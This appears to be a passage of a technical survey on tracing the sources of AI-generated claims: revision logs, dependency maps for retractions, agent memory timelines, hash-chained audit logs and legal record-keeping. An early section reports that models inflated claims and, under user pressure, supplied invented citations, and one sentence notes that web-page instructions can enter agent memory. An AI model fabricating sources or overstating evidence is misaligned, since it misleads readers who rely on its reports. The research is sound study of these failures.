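The log records the reason for the revision, the claims it changed, any new evidence they need and the owner's decision. Each claim also has its own record, with its exact text, evidence, approval status and change history.

In a preliminary test, Jha and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 three cautious paragraphs with invented data and asked for versions "more polished and compelling for a top-tier journal". A program counted a revision as drifting if it added an unsupported number or a superlative, or removed a hedge such as "may". All 45 revisions drifted without the rules, and 28 of 45 drifted when the prompt included a shortened version of them. With the rules, added superlatives fell from 56 to zero and removed hedges fell from 151 to 40. Counting words is a crude test because it can't distinguish a hedge that the evidence requires from an unnecessary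 one.

The rules exist only as instructions to the model, and pressure from a user can lead it to break them. In a related test, the models correctly left placeholders for topics that none of the supplied papers covered. When the user insisted that the journal's editor would not accept placeholders, GPT-4o mini supplied invented citations or papers from outside the approved set for 26 of 36 topics, and GPT-5.2 did so for 2 of 24. Jha and colleagues want software to enforce the rules instead. A program like Reactant's kernel could block a revision that lacks the owner's approval, but someone would still have to judge whether a result's meaning had changed.

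Models asked to satisfy a reviewer mostly weakened claims in one study, while models asked to make a paragraph compelling strengthened them in the other. The studies used different models and measures, but the request evidently explains much of how a claim changes, so a revision record should quote the request.

### The entry for a corrected figure

Suppose a pharmacist reads the doctor's answer and finds that the article reports a 13 percent drop in relapses, and that the 30 percent figure is for hospital admissions. The pharmacist asks the model to correct the sentence and approves the result. The revision entry could look like this, with each field marked as logged, declared or inferred.

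| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sentence 2, version 1 to version 2 | Logged |
| Earlier wording | The drug cut relapses by 30 percent | Logged |
| Later wording | The drug cut relapses by 13 percent | Logged |
| Request | "Correct the relapse figure from the article's results table" | Logged |
| Changed by | Model, version, date and time | Logged |
| Approved by | The pharmacist, date and time | Logged |
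| Link between wordings | "30" transformed into "13" | Declared by the model |
| Reason | 30 percent was the drop in hospital admissions | Declared by the pharmacist |
| Source | Same article and version; now the row for relapses | Declared by the model |
| Kind of change | Correction of a value; certainty and scope kept | Inferred |
| Support | Version 1: no. Version 2: yes. Name of the checker | Inferred |
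| Influence | No test yet for version 2 | – |
| Claims to recheck | Sentence 3 | Inferred |

If an automated checker had accepted the 30 percent figure, the entry should keep that verdict next to the corrected one. The old verdict would show that the checker had confused two outcomes, and other claims it approved may contain the same mistake. An earlier ablation test should also stay with the old wording, since it measured what made the model write "30", not "13".

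Sentence 3, which describes the drug as "therefore worth offering", is unchanged, so a comparison of the two versions would not highlight it. But the benefit behind that advice is now less than half as large. If the doctor reconsiders the advice and decides to keep it, that decision needs an entry too.

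## Finding the claims affected when a source is withdrawn

Suppose the journal retracts the article behind the doctor's answer. The relapse figure cites the article directly, but the recommendation relies on it only indirectly, so a program has to follow a dependency map to find both.

### Truth maintenance

AI researchers began building such maps in the 1970s for programs that reason in steps. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a system that attaches a justification to each belief. When a belief changes, the system re-evaluates every belief that depends on it.

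As de Kleer (1986) explains in *An Assumption-based TMS*, every belief in Doyle's system is either "in" (believed) or "out". A justification names beliefs that must be in and others that must be out. The justification for the doctor's recommendation could require "relapses fell by 30 percent" to be in and "the drug has serious side effects" to be out. The recommendation would then become out if the journal retracted the article or if someone added a report of serious side effects.

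Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time, so it is awkward to work out what would happen without the article. De Kleer's system gives each belief a label that lists every minimal set of assumptions from which it can be derived. In the table, R, A and B are the assumptions that the registry entry, the article and a conference abstract, respectively, are reliable. The abstract reports the same 30 percent as the article.

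| Claim | Follows from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 412 patients enrolled | Registry entry | {R} |
| Relapses fell by 30 percent | Article, or abstract | {A}, {B} |
| The drug is worth offering | Both claims above | {R, A}, {R, B} |

If the journal retracts the article (A), a program removes every set that contains A. The relapse figure still has {B} and the recommendation still has {R, B}, so both remain supported. Without the abstract (B), neither would have a set left after the retraction. The recommendation's label has the same structure as the how-provenance polynomial R·A + R·B.

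These systems work because the reasoning program reports every inference it makes. A language model keeps no such log, so newer systems either extract the links between claims from text or prompt the model to list them.

### Extracting the map from a conversation

In *Grounded Continuation*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) extract the links from a conversation. A language model, the Interpreter, translates each utterance into one or more of eight operations. A conventional program, the engine, then applies them to a dependency map.

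| Operation | Main effect on the map | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Adds a claim that rests on no other | "The registry lists 412 patients" |
| Hypothesize | Adds a claim and the records it rests on | "So the drug may be worth offering" |
| Support | Adds evidence to the records a claim rests on | "An abstract gives the same figure" |
| Undermine | Marks a claim as weakened | "The follow-up was short" |
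| Revise | Marks a claim as abandoned | "That figure was wrong" |
| Expand awareness | Adds a possibility nobody had considered | "It may refer to hospital admissions" |
| Resolve | Marks a claim as settled | "We agree to offer it" |
| Question | Stores an open question | "Why did relapses fall?" |

A claim is in good standing if the map marks it as active or settled. To check a new statement, the engine starts at its record and follows the links back to everything the statement depends on. It accepts the statement only if every record along the way is in good standing.

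To trace a withdrawal, the engine follows the links in the opposite direction. Let Dep(α) be the set of records that α rests on. The records directly affected by the withdrawal of β are

Affected(β) = {α : β ∈ Dep(α)}

The engine starts with X<sub>0</sub> = Affected(β) and repeatedly adds whatever rests on the records it already has:

X<sub>k+1</sub> = X<sub>k</sub> ∪ {α : Dep(α) ∩ X<sub>k</sub> ≠ ∅}

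It stops when the set no longer grows. The result is the affected set, Affected\*(β).

In the doctor's example, let r be the registry entry, a the article, and s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> the three sentences. Then Dep(s<sub>1</sub>) = {r}, Dep(s<sub>2</sub>) = {a} and Dep(s<sub>3</sub>) = {s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>}. If someone withdraws the relapse figure, s<sub>2</sub>, the affected set is {s<sub>3</sub>}. The engine flags the recommendation but not the enrolment figure, because s<sub>1</sub> does not depend on s<sub>2</sub>. If the journal retracts the article, X<sub>0</sub> is {s<sub>2</sub>} and X<sub>1</sub> is {s<sub>2</sub>, s<sub>3</sub>}, where the process stops.

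The query reports these records without changing their standing. In one test conversation from He and colleagues, a team chooses software for shared editing, partly because nobody has confirmed a plan for long-running documents. When the company confirms the plan, the query flags that choice for review but not the team's reasons for rejecting other designs.

### What the proof covers

He and colleagues prove that the affected set contains exactly the records with a recorded path to the withdrawn one. This holds whether or not the recorded links are right. If the Interpreter misses the link between the relapse figure and the recommendation, the query for s<sub>2</sub> returns an empty set, and the recommendation is still treated as valid. If it records a false link, the query flags a claim that the withdrawal doesn't affect.

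The tests of the retraction query used correct links. In all 64 scenarios, drawn from medical and financial case files, the query found every dependent step and no others. Looking only one link back gave the full answer in 13. Any program that followed the links correctly would also score 100 percent, because He and colleagues had confirmed that the expected answers were exactly the steps reachable through the links. GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it read only the relevant chain of steps, and 61 when it read the whole case outline of about 51,000 tokens.

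Extraction is harder in realistic conversation. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn conversation in which three engineers trace a fault, and asked models to name the operations in each turn. With full definitions and a summary of the current map, Claude Sonnet 4 named exactly the right operations in 63 percent of turns and GPT-4o in 52 percent. On the four turns where a claim's standing or the range of possibilities changed, the figures were 30 and 50 percent. The test used one short conversation, and the scores cover the operations but not the links that a retraction query needs.

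### Does the map improve answers?

The main experiments test whether a map helps a model answer questions after facts have changed. ReviseQA has 930 logic problems, each edited seven times, and the model must judge a conclusion again after each edit. The FactConsolidation part of MemoryAgentBench gives the model a long list of numbered facts and asks for the current values. Later facts in the list replace 35 to 40 percent of the facts. Some questions need one fact and others need a chain of several. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the weakest and strongest of five models. In these experiments, the engine received the benchmarks' changes in structured form, so the Interpreter did not have to extract them.

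| Test | Model | Text without retrieval | RAG | Dependency map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, all seven answers right | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8 | 14.9 | 20.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 16.1 | 24.2 | 34.8 |
| FactConsolidation, one fact | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3 | 46.3 | 97.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 40.0 (shortest list only) | 95.0 | 97.8 |
| FactConsolidation, several facts | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5 | 4.0 | 64.2 |
| | GPT-4o | 6.0 (shortest list only) | 13.0 | 73.8 |

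On ReviseQA, the RAG system already searched the edited text, so the map's advantage there probably comes from selecting relevant premises rather than from hiding outdated ones.

In other runs, GPT-4o extracted every change from the raw text, and accuracy changed little. On ReviseQA, it differed by at most 2.3 percentage points after two edits or all seven, and was sometimes higher with the raw text. On the two shorter FactConsolidation lists, it differed by at most 1.5 points for the three models tested. GPT-4o recorded a removal for 4,355 of the 4,361 ReviseQA edits that retired a premise the conclusion relied on.

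These texts are unusually easy to extract facts from, though. ReviseQA states its edits explicitly, and the FactConsolidation facts are short sentences such as "The capital of India is New Delhi", which He and colleagues could also parse with 37 handwritten templates and a simple fallback rule. A later fact changes India's capital to Grosseto, but the benchmark still expects New Delhi as the answer to a question that depends on what the capital is. Out of 400 questions that need several facts, He and colleagues found 61 where the facts leading to the expected answer included one that had been replaced, so a system that updates correctly can lose marks on them.

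BEAM, a set of 20 long open-ended conversations, is a more realistic test with no structured updates. GPT-4o extracted 53,222 statements and retired 18,696 of them. On questions whose evidence included a statement that someone later revised, the map scored 0.249 out of 1 and RAG scored 0.202. On questions where none of the evidence had been revised, the map scored 0.347 and RAG scored 0.353. The map therefore helped a little on the questions with revised evidence, as it should, but it also determined which questions counted as revised, so any extraction errors affect the comparison.

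### A fast query on an expensive map

A retraction query took 0.25 to 0.46 microseconds on simulated conversations of up to 2,000 turns. The affected set averaged less than one claim, so the engine usually had almost nothing to follow. Query time grows with the number of affected claims.

Building the map takes far more tokens than querying it. GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to process a 6,000-token list of facts and 494,700 tokens for a 32,000-token list, about 15 tokens for each token of input. He and colleagues calculate that the map makes up for this after about 16 questions, compared with rereading the whole list for each one. RAG is the more realistic alternative. Its prompts averaged roughly 780 tokens, compared with 135 for the map, so the map would need about 150 questions to save as many tokens as building it used on the shorter list, and about 750 on the longer one. Accuracy is a better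 reason to use the map than token savings.

### Claims with more than one source

The definitions from He and colleagues treat every recorded support as necessary. If the conference abstract also supports the relapse figure, Dep(s<sub>2</sub>) becomes {a, b}. Retracting the article then flags the relapse figure and the recommendation, although the abstract still supports both. Once the map marks the article as abandoned, the engine would also reject any new statement that depends on the relapse figure. Adding a second source therefore makes a claim more likely to be flagged, because retracting either source is enough. That is tolerable if the flagged claims are only rechecked, but wrong if a program deletes them all.

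Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, returns to de Kleer's labels and has the model write them. Claude Sonnet built a graph of facts from 300 cancer-research abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had since retracted. For everything it added, it also had to write a "receipt" listing alternative bundles of evidence, each supposedly sufficient by itself. If L(a) is the receipt for item a, and D is the withdrawn evidence, then a survives when

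S ∩ D = ∅ for at least one bundle S in L(a)

A receipt is a declared link, so Choudhary audited the receipts by ablation, removing the withdrawn evidence and asking the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. An item counted as alive if the model answered yes at least four times, and as dead if it answered yes at most once.

Reliability depended on what the receipt covered. Some receipts backed a single decision that two names refer to the same thing. Over ten random withdrawals, 18 percent of these wrongly kept an item in place, compared with 41 percent for summaries of several sentences. The prompt had asked for the evidence behind each sentence, but the software stored it as one list for the whole summary, so evidence for one sentence could keep all the others in place. When the model wrote a separate receipt for each sentence, the receipts matched the audit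 100 percent of the time for the retracted papers and 88 percent in a test that withdrew one kind of relation. The model also wrote more and shorter sentences, going from 181 averaging 16 words to 857 averaging 7.

Choudhary then ran 300 searches on the graph and counted those whose top ten results included something the audit had marked as dead.

| Cleanup after the 61 retractions | Contaminated searches |
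|---|---|
| None | 32.2% |
| Delete only facts that no remaining paper states | 28.0% |
| Follow the receipts | 0.8% |
| Follow the receipts, but delete every affected summary | 0.4% |
| Delete everything linked to a retracted paper | 0.0% |

The last method ignores alternative sources, much as He and colleagues' query does, but it lost at most 1.6 percentage points of the results that a perfect cleanup would have kept. In this collection, tracing indirect dependents therefore mattered much more than recording alternatives. Alternatives may matter more where many sources repeat the same claims. Asking for them cost only an estimated $0.30 for the whole graph.

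Rebuilding the graph without the retracted papers would not show what depended on them, because two builds from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the retracted papers changed only 6,248. The audit can still count an item as alive when nothing in the collection supports it, because a model may reproduce a conclusion from parametric memory after its last source has been removed.

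Labels and receipts don't establish that two sources are independent. An article and a conference abstract may report the same trial. If the journal retracts the article because someone fabricated the data, the abstract should be withdrawn as a source too, but if the reason is plagiarism in the introduction, the result may still be valid. A map can handle this if it contains the trial's data as a separate record that both publications depend on. Someone then has to read the retraction notice and decide whether to withdraw the data record or only the article.

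Repairing the flagged claims can also introduce errors. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents kept a list of failed checks from earlier revisions. The list let a GLM model finish the same repairs with fewer calls, but the extra opportunities sometimes led a DeepSeek model to spread an error from an earlier claim to later ones.

### When a fact held and when the system learned it

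A source that was correct when written can also become outdated. Zep, a memory system for AI agents, handles this with a graph called Graphiti, which keeps two timelines. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls them valid time (when an event occurs) and transaction time (when the system records it).

Suppose a trial grows from 400 to 412 patients on 1 May, but an agent does not read the updated registry entry until 1 June. If the agent tells a doctor on 15 May that the trial has 400 patients, the valid time (1 May) shows that the answer was out of date, and the transaction time (1 June) shows that the agent could not have known. If the agent gives the same answer on 15 June, it has ignored its own memory. Both dates are needed to distinguish these cases.

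Some systems don't keep the two timelines separate. *ElephantBroker* (2026) ends an old fact's validity when the system takes in the new one, so its record would wrongly show 400 patients until 1 June. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) keeps every old version, but deleting a memory closes both its intervals. If an agent deleted the relapse figure after the retraction, the record would look as though the drug had worked until the day of the deletion. A retraction therefore needs its own field, because an end date cannot show that a claim never had sound support.

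Keeping the old record is still right. *PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agent memory, points out that a superseded record remains the correct answer to a question about the past. For example, the answer to "How many patients were in the trial in April?" should still be 400.

Dates alone do not show what else has to change. According to He and colleagues, Zep invalidates conflicting facts but has no specified way to trace the effects on conclusions drawn from them. It could therefore replace the relapse figure but leave the recommendation unchanged. New information also rarely includes a reference to the old claims it overturns. In an example in *TRACE* (2026), a later conversation about trains does not invalidate a travel itinerary, but a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation tied to the old destination. TRACE first proposes many pairs of earlier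 statements and later evidence, then uses a verifier to check whether each pair is incompatible.

### Models that go on using old sources

Language models are poor at recognising retracted papers from memory. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models without web access on the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. The models wrongly classified the articles as not retracted in 82 to 88 percent of cases, and when they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. There were only 28 false alarms in a comparison set of 34,070 articles. The test did not measure how often models rely on retracted work, but *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which OLMo-3-7B confidently repeats invalidated findings.

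Models do not reliably update their conclusions when told about a correction. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, had models list the rules that fit a series of examples. Suppose a model is told that the numbers 3, 8, 1 do not follow the hidden rule. It should eliminate "the sum is greater than 10". If it is then told that they do follow the rule, it should restore that option and eliminate "the numbers increase". Qwen3.5-9B failed to update correctly in 60 percent of these tests, with a test counted as failed if any of three attempts was wrong. Instructing the model to track the valid evidence raised the failure rate to 69 percent, while training it with a reward for the correct list cut the rate to 8 percent.

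Keeping old material out of the prompt works better. Version-aware retrieval does this by searching only the current version of each source. He and colleagues tested the idea on the FactConsolidation lists by running one search method on all the facts and then only on those still current. GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 98.0 percent on questions that need one fact. On questions that need several, it rose only from 6.5 to 22.8 percent, but reached 71.5 percent when the program followed links between current facts instead of searching for similar words. The filter depends on knowing which facts are current, which was simple in this test because the higher-numbered fact always replaced the lower-numbered one.

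A web page can change without notice, as some weather pages did during the audit of Google's AI Overviews by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. A system that saved the cited passage can compare it with the current page and repeat the support test only if that passage has changed. Comparing whole pages would raise many false alarms, because a new advertisement or menu would also count as a change. If the passage has changed, the system should treat the claim as withdrawn until it passes the test again, and use the map to find the claims that depend on it.

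A hospital that deletes the retracted article from its collection may still get the "30 percent" figure from its model, because filtering the documents does not remove what the model learned in training.

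## Storing and protecting the records, and what it costs

A program can trace a retraction to the claims it affects only if someone kept the evidence. If the journal retracts the article a year after the doctor's question, an auditor needs the text the model read when it answered. By then the web page may have changed, and the company may have withdrawn the model.

### What the log has to contain

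| Item to keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model name, exact version and settings | Rerun the same model, if it is still available |
| Full prompt, including the developer's hidden instructions | See what the model was responding to, and repeat an ablation |
| Retrieved text in full, with its address and date | Test support against what the model read |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | Check a calculation or a search |
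| The answer, and the list of claims taken from it | Find content that the splitter dropped or changed |
| Citation links, each marked as logged, inferred or declared | Decide how far to trust each link |
| Verdicts, with the checker's version and instructions | Find other claims that a faulty checker approved |
| Revisions, with the request and the approval | Follow a figure from one wording to the next |

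The retrieved text is the easiest item to lose permanently. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a logging system that stores a hash of each source an agent retrieves. A hash can confirm that a saved copy matches the original, but nobody can rebuild a lost text from it.

Their recorder omits the model's written reasoning, partly because it can contain private information and partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. This loses less than it seems to, since a model can cite a passage it did not use or act on a memory it never mentions. For that reason, Wang and colleagues class a link taken from a model's stated reasoning as declared.

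Some research systems already keep most of the items in the table. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present BLAZE in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence*. BLAZE links claims to evidence and stores failed experiments, reviews, revisions and approvals. The researchers say their three case analyses do not establish general gains in reliability, efficiency or quality.

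Even a log of every token would not record support or influence. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to rerun the agent and on a consistent procedure for judging support.

### How a claim loses its source

A claim's source can be untraceable even when the log is complete. In the invented example below, one agent reads an article and saves a note, and weeks later another agent uses the note to advise a doctor.

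| Step | Text | Information lost unless the system records it |
|---|---|---|
| Article | In patients under 50, relapses fell by 30 percent | – |
| Summary | Relapses fell by 30 percent | The age limit and the original sentence |
| Memory | The drug is effective | The figure, and the fact that this is an inference |
| Message to another agent | We know the drug is effective | Who concluded this, and whether anyone checked it |
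| Answer | The drug is worth offering | Any connection to the article |

The log may list all five steps in the right order, but the order alone does not show that one text came from another. Searching for matching words would not help either, because the last three texts share almost no wording with the article's finding.

Wang and colleagues would record a "derive" link each time an agent turns one text into another. The link shows where the content came from, but not whether the change was correct. For example, the summary derives from the article, but the article does not support it for patients over 50. If nobody has judged support, their scheme can still connect the article to the final claim with a "candidate" link, which means only that content may have passed from the article to the claim.

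The best time to record a memory's source is when the agent writes the memory. Wang and colleagues say each memory should include its source, date, author, supporting evidence and the operation that produced it, such as summarising. They also want systems to distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. Without this information, anyone checking a memory later can examine only its wording.

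All seven memory systems that the survey rates at least partly support recording writes and retrievals, but none fully handles conflicts between memories or checks memories against evidence. The other rated systems that do both track influence from outside the memory, and their results last only for the current session. These gaps also matter for security, because a false instruction on a web page can enter an agent's memory and affect its actions in a later session, when the page is no longer among the visible sources.

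When several agents work together, the record also needs to show which agent introduced a claim, which message carried it and which agent verified it. It is unclear how often claims lose their sources in practice, because none of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey tests the whole path from evidence to answer. The survey covers 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may have missed some.

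### Making changes visible

Whoever runs an agent usually also holds its log and could edit it. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found none that reported protection against such edits. Developers can do without that protection when they use the logs to fix their own software, but an outside auditor needs it.

An append-only log is one to which programs may add entries but never change or delete them. A hash chain makes violations of that rule visible. *NovaFabric* traces the idea to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents, which later researchers adapted to logs on computers that an attacker might take over. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents are allowed to do, builds its chain as follows:

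1. The program writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same bytes.
2. It combines the entry with its number and the previous entry's hash, and computes the SHA-256 hash of the result.
3. It stores the new hash, which becomes part of the next entry.
4. To check the log, a verifier repeats the calculation from the first entry and reports the first mismatch.

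If e<sub>i</sub> is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then

h<sub>i</sub> = H(h<sub>i−1</sub>, i, e<sub>i</sub>)

The next table shows three entries for the doctor's answer, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text of the article | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | The drug cut relapses by 30 percent | 7c1e | b94a |
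| 3 | Checker's verdict: supported | b94a | 20d7 |

If someone changes "30" to "13" in entry 2, its hash no longer matches b94a, the value stored in entry 3. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute the hashes of entry 2 and every later entry.

A digital signature makes it harder to replace log entries undetected. The logging program signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider without the secret key cannot produce valid replacements, but an operator who holds the key can still rewrite and sign the whole log. Only a hash stored outside the operator's control would expose that rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log the operator runs may reveal tampering but still requires trust in the operator.

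The end of a chain is also vulnerable, because no later entry contains the last hash. In a short test in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), the verifier caught altered entries and forged signatures but missed entries deleted from the end, since nothing recorded how long the log should be.

The Agent Flight Recorder deals with this by closing the log in batches, of 100 events in the main tests. The program hashes the events in a batch, then combines the hashes in pairs until a single one, the Merkle root, remains. An auditor can confirm that an event belongs to a batch of 100 with just seven other hashes. The program then combines the Merkle root M<sub>t</sub> of batch t with the previous batch's result:

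R<sub>t</sub> = H(M<sub>t</sub>, R<sub>t−1</sub>)

It publishes R<sub>t</sub>, which is only 32 bytes long, on a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten places in a log of 10,000 events. The table shows how often their verifier detected the tampering.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and batches | Chain, batches and publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
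| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Keep two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone did not detect changes to the final event. Two versions of a log can each be internally valid, so an auditor needs a published value to tell which one the operator originally committed to. These results follow largely from how hashes work, and they hold only if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the values to compare. Most organisations do not need to publish on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for internal audits if it is kept on storage that prevents overwriting. They recommend a public blockchain for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral record keeper.

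### Intact but wrong

If a checker mistakenly marked the 30 percent figure as supported, the hash chain would preserve that verdict with a valid signature. The chain would also remain valid if the software had never logged one of the retrieved passages. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their design goals and warn that nobody can rely on entries written after an attacker takes over the machine.

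An auditor can find missing entries in an agent's log only by comparing it with a record that the agent does not write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, and the mail server's log shows that the email was sent. But the permission server's log, which is complete for the period, contains no approval for it, so the firm's statement is false. For another email, the permission server's log no longer exists, so the correct verdict is "undecidable".

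An auditor of the doctor's answer could similarly ask the search service which passages it delivered. If the service's list includes a passage missing from the agent's log, the log is incomplete, even if every hash is valid.

### The cost of keeping and checking records

Protecting a log takes very little time or storage. Recording an event in the full Agent Flight Recorder took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The 512 bytes do not include a full copy of every retrieved document. Closing a batch took about 30 milliseconds, but a program can do this in the background. In a laptop test of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the security checks for a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds, or 0.02 percent of a one-second model call.

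Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated, from measured computation and assumed fees, that publishing the hashes for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. Publishing every 10 events instead of every 100 would give an attacker less time to alter unpublished entries, but would cost ten times as much.

Checking the claims is far more expensive. The following estimate is for one answer with 20 claims and ten retrieved passages. It assumes that:

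- the question and instructions take 500 tokens, each passage 300 and the answer 600, so the original run uses 4,100 tokens;
- one model call splits the answer into claims, reading 1,000 tokens and writing 600;
- each claim cites one passage, and a judge reads 500 tokens and writes 20 to test it;
- the influence test removes one passage at a time and measures the probability of the original answer, at 3,800 tokens per run;
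- a person needs two minutes to review a claim;
- a token takes four bytes, and each retrieval, model call and check adds one 512-byte log entry.

The middle column of results covers three high-stakes claims, for which the system removes each of the ten passages in turn. For the last column, it removes only the three passages those claims cite. It stores the full prompt, passages and answer in every case.

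| Extra cost | All 20 claims | Three claims, ten passages removed | Three claims, three passages removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 1,600 tokens | 1,600 tokens | 1,600 tokens |
| Support tests | 10,400 tokens | 1,560 tokens | 1,560 tokens |
| Influence tests | 38,000 tokens | 38,000 tokens | 11,400 tokens |
| Total | 50,000 tokens | 41,160 tokens | 14,560 tokens |
| Model calls | 31 | 14 | 7 |
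| Storage | 33 kB | 25 kB | 21 kB |
| Review | 40 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |

Checking everything uses about 12 times as many tokens as writing the answer. Checking only three claims saves just 18 percent of the extra tokens if the system still removes each of the ten passages in turn, because each run gives new probabilities for every claim. Removing only the cited passages saves much more but would miss an uncited passage that influenced the answer. A dependency map would add roughly 9,000 tokens for the answer at the rate He and colleagues measured.

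The largest cost is people's time. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, the checks on all 20 claims cost $0.15, while a reviewer spending two minutes on each claim at $60 an hour costs $40. The two minutes are a guess, and following up a difficult source could take much longer. Correcting the source links in TROVE took about 510 hours.

The checks need not cause a problematic delay, since most can run in parallel or after the doctor has received the answer. Writing the 33 log entries would take less than two milliseconds. But if a commercial interface does not provide the probability of a given text, the system has to generate a new answer for each influence test, and output tokens usually cost more than input tokens.

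A million fully checked answers would take up about 33 gigabytes, so storage cost gives little reason to save only the high-stakes claims. Nobody can be sure in advance which claims will matter. The enrolment figure of 412 might look unimportant until someone questions whether the trial was large enough. A sensible compromise is to store the inputs and outputs of every run but check only the high-stakes claims at first. Someone can test the other claims for support later, and for influence too if the original model is still available. The main objection to storing everything is privacy.

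### The order to keep ChatGPT's logs

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles. On 13 May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the outputs of paying developers, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days.

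According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT. It did not apply to Enterprise or Edu, or to developers with "zero data retention" agreements, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. A hospital with such an agreement would have to keep its own records, because OpenAI would have none to examine.

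OpenAI's general duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement the court approved in October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI still had to keep the data it already held, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts.

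The dispute then moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised conversations. In her view, OpenAI had not explained how this threatened users' privacy, given the court's protective order (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit*, 2025). A district judge upheld the decision in January 2026 (MLex, *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026). In March, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

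In July 2026, the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, that OpenAI deleted conversation logs and for two years concealed tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

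Logs of this kind can show that ChatGPT reproduced part of an article, but an output alone cannot show whether the text came from training data or from a web page retrieved during the conversation. Even a court order covering millions of conversations therefore does not produce a history of each claim.

### Record-keeping and deletion in the EU

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build in the automatic recording of events. The original deadline for most of these systems was August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year delayed it. Zhao gives the current dates:

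- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring;
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, listed in Annex I, such as toys and lifts.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment mainly provided extra time and that its other changes are "more cosmetic than real". A tool that summarises trials for a doctor may fall outside both groups.

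Article 12 of the Act requires logs that help identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and the organisations using a system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for the doctor's answer if the journal retracts the article years later. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years, but it describes the system rather than its individual answers.

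The Act specifies particular log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not require a link between each claim and its source, a test of whether the source supports or influenced the claim, or a revision history. As Zhao observes, Article 12 also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about an AI system.

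Another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows organisations to hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and only for as long as they need it. People can also demand that an organisation delete data about them, unless, for example, it has a legal duty to keep the data or needs it to defend a legal claim. A log of the doctor's question could contain a patient's diagnosis, and a log of an agent's work could also contain passwords and confidential documents.

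Deleting an entry would break an ordinary hash chain. *aiAuthZ* therefore encrypts the sensitive content and computes the chain from hashes of it. When the retention period ends, the program erases the encrypted content but keeps the hashes, so a verifier can still check the chain. The program also records the erasure as a new entry.

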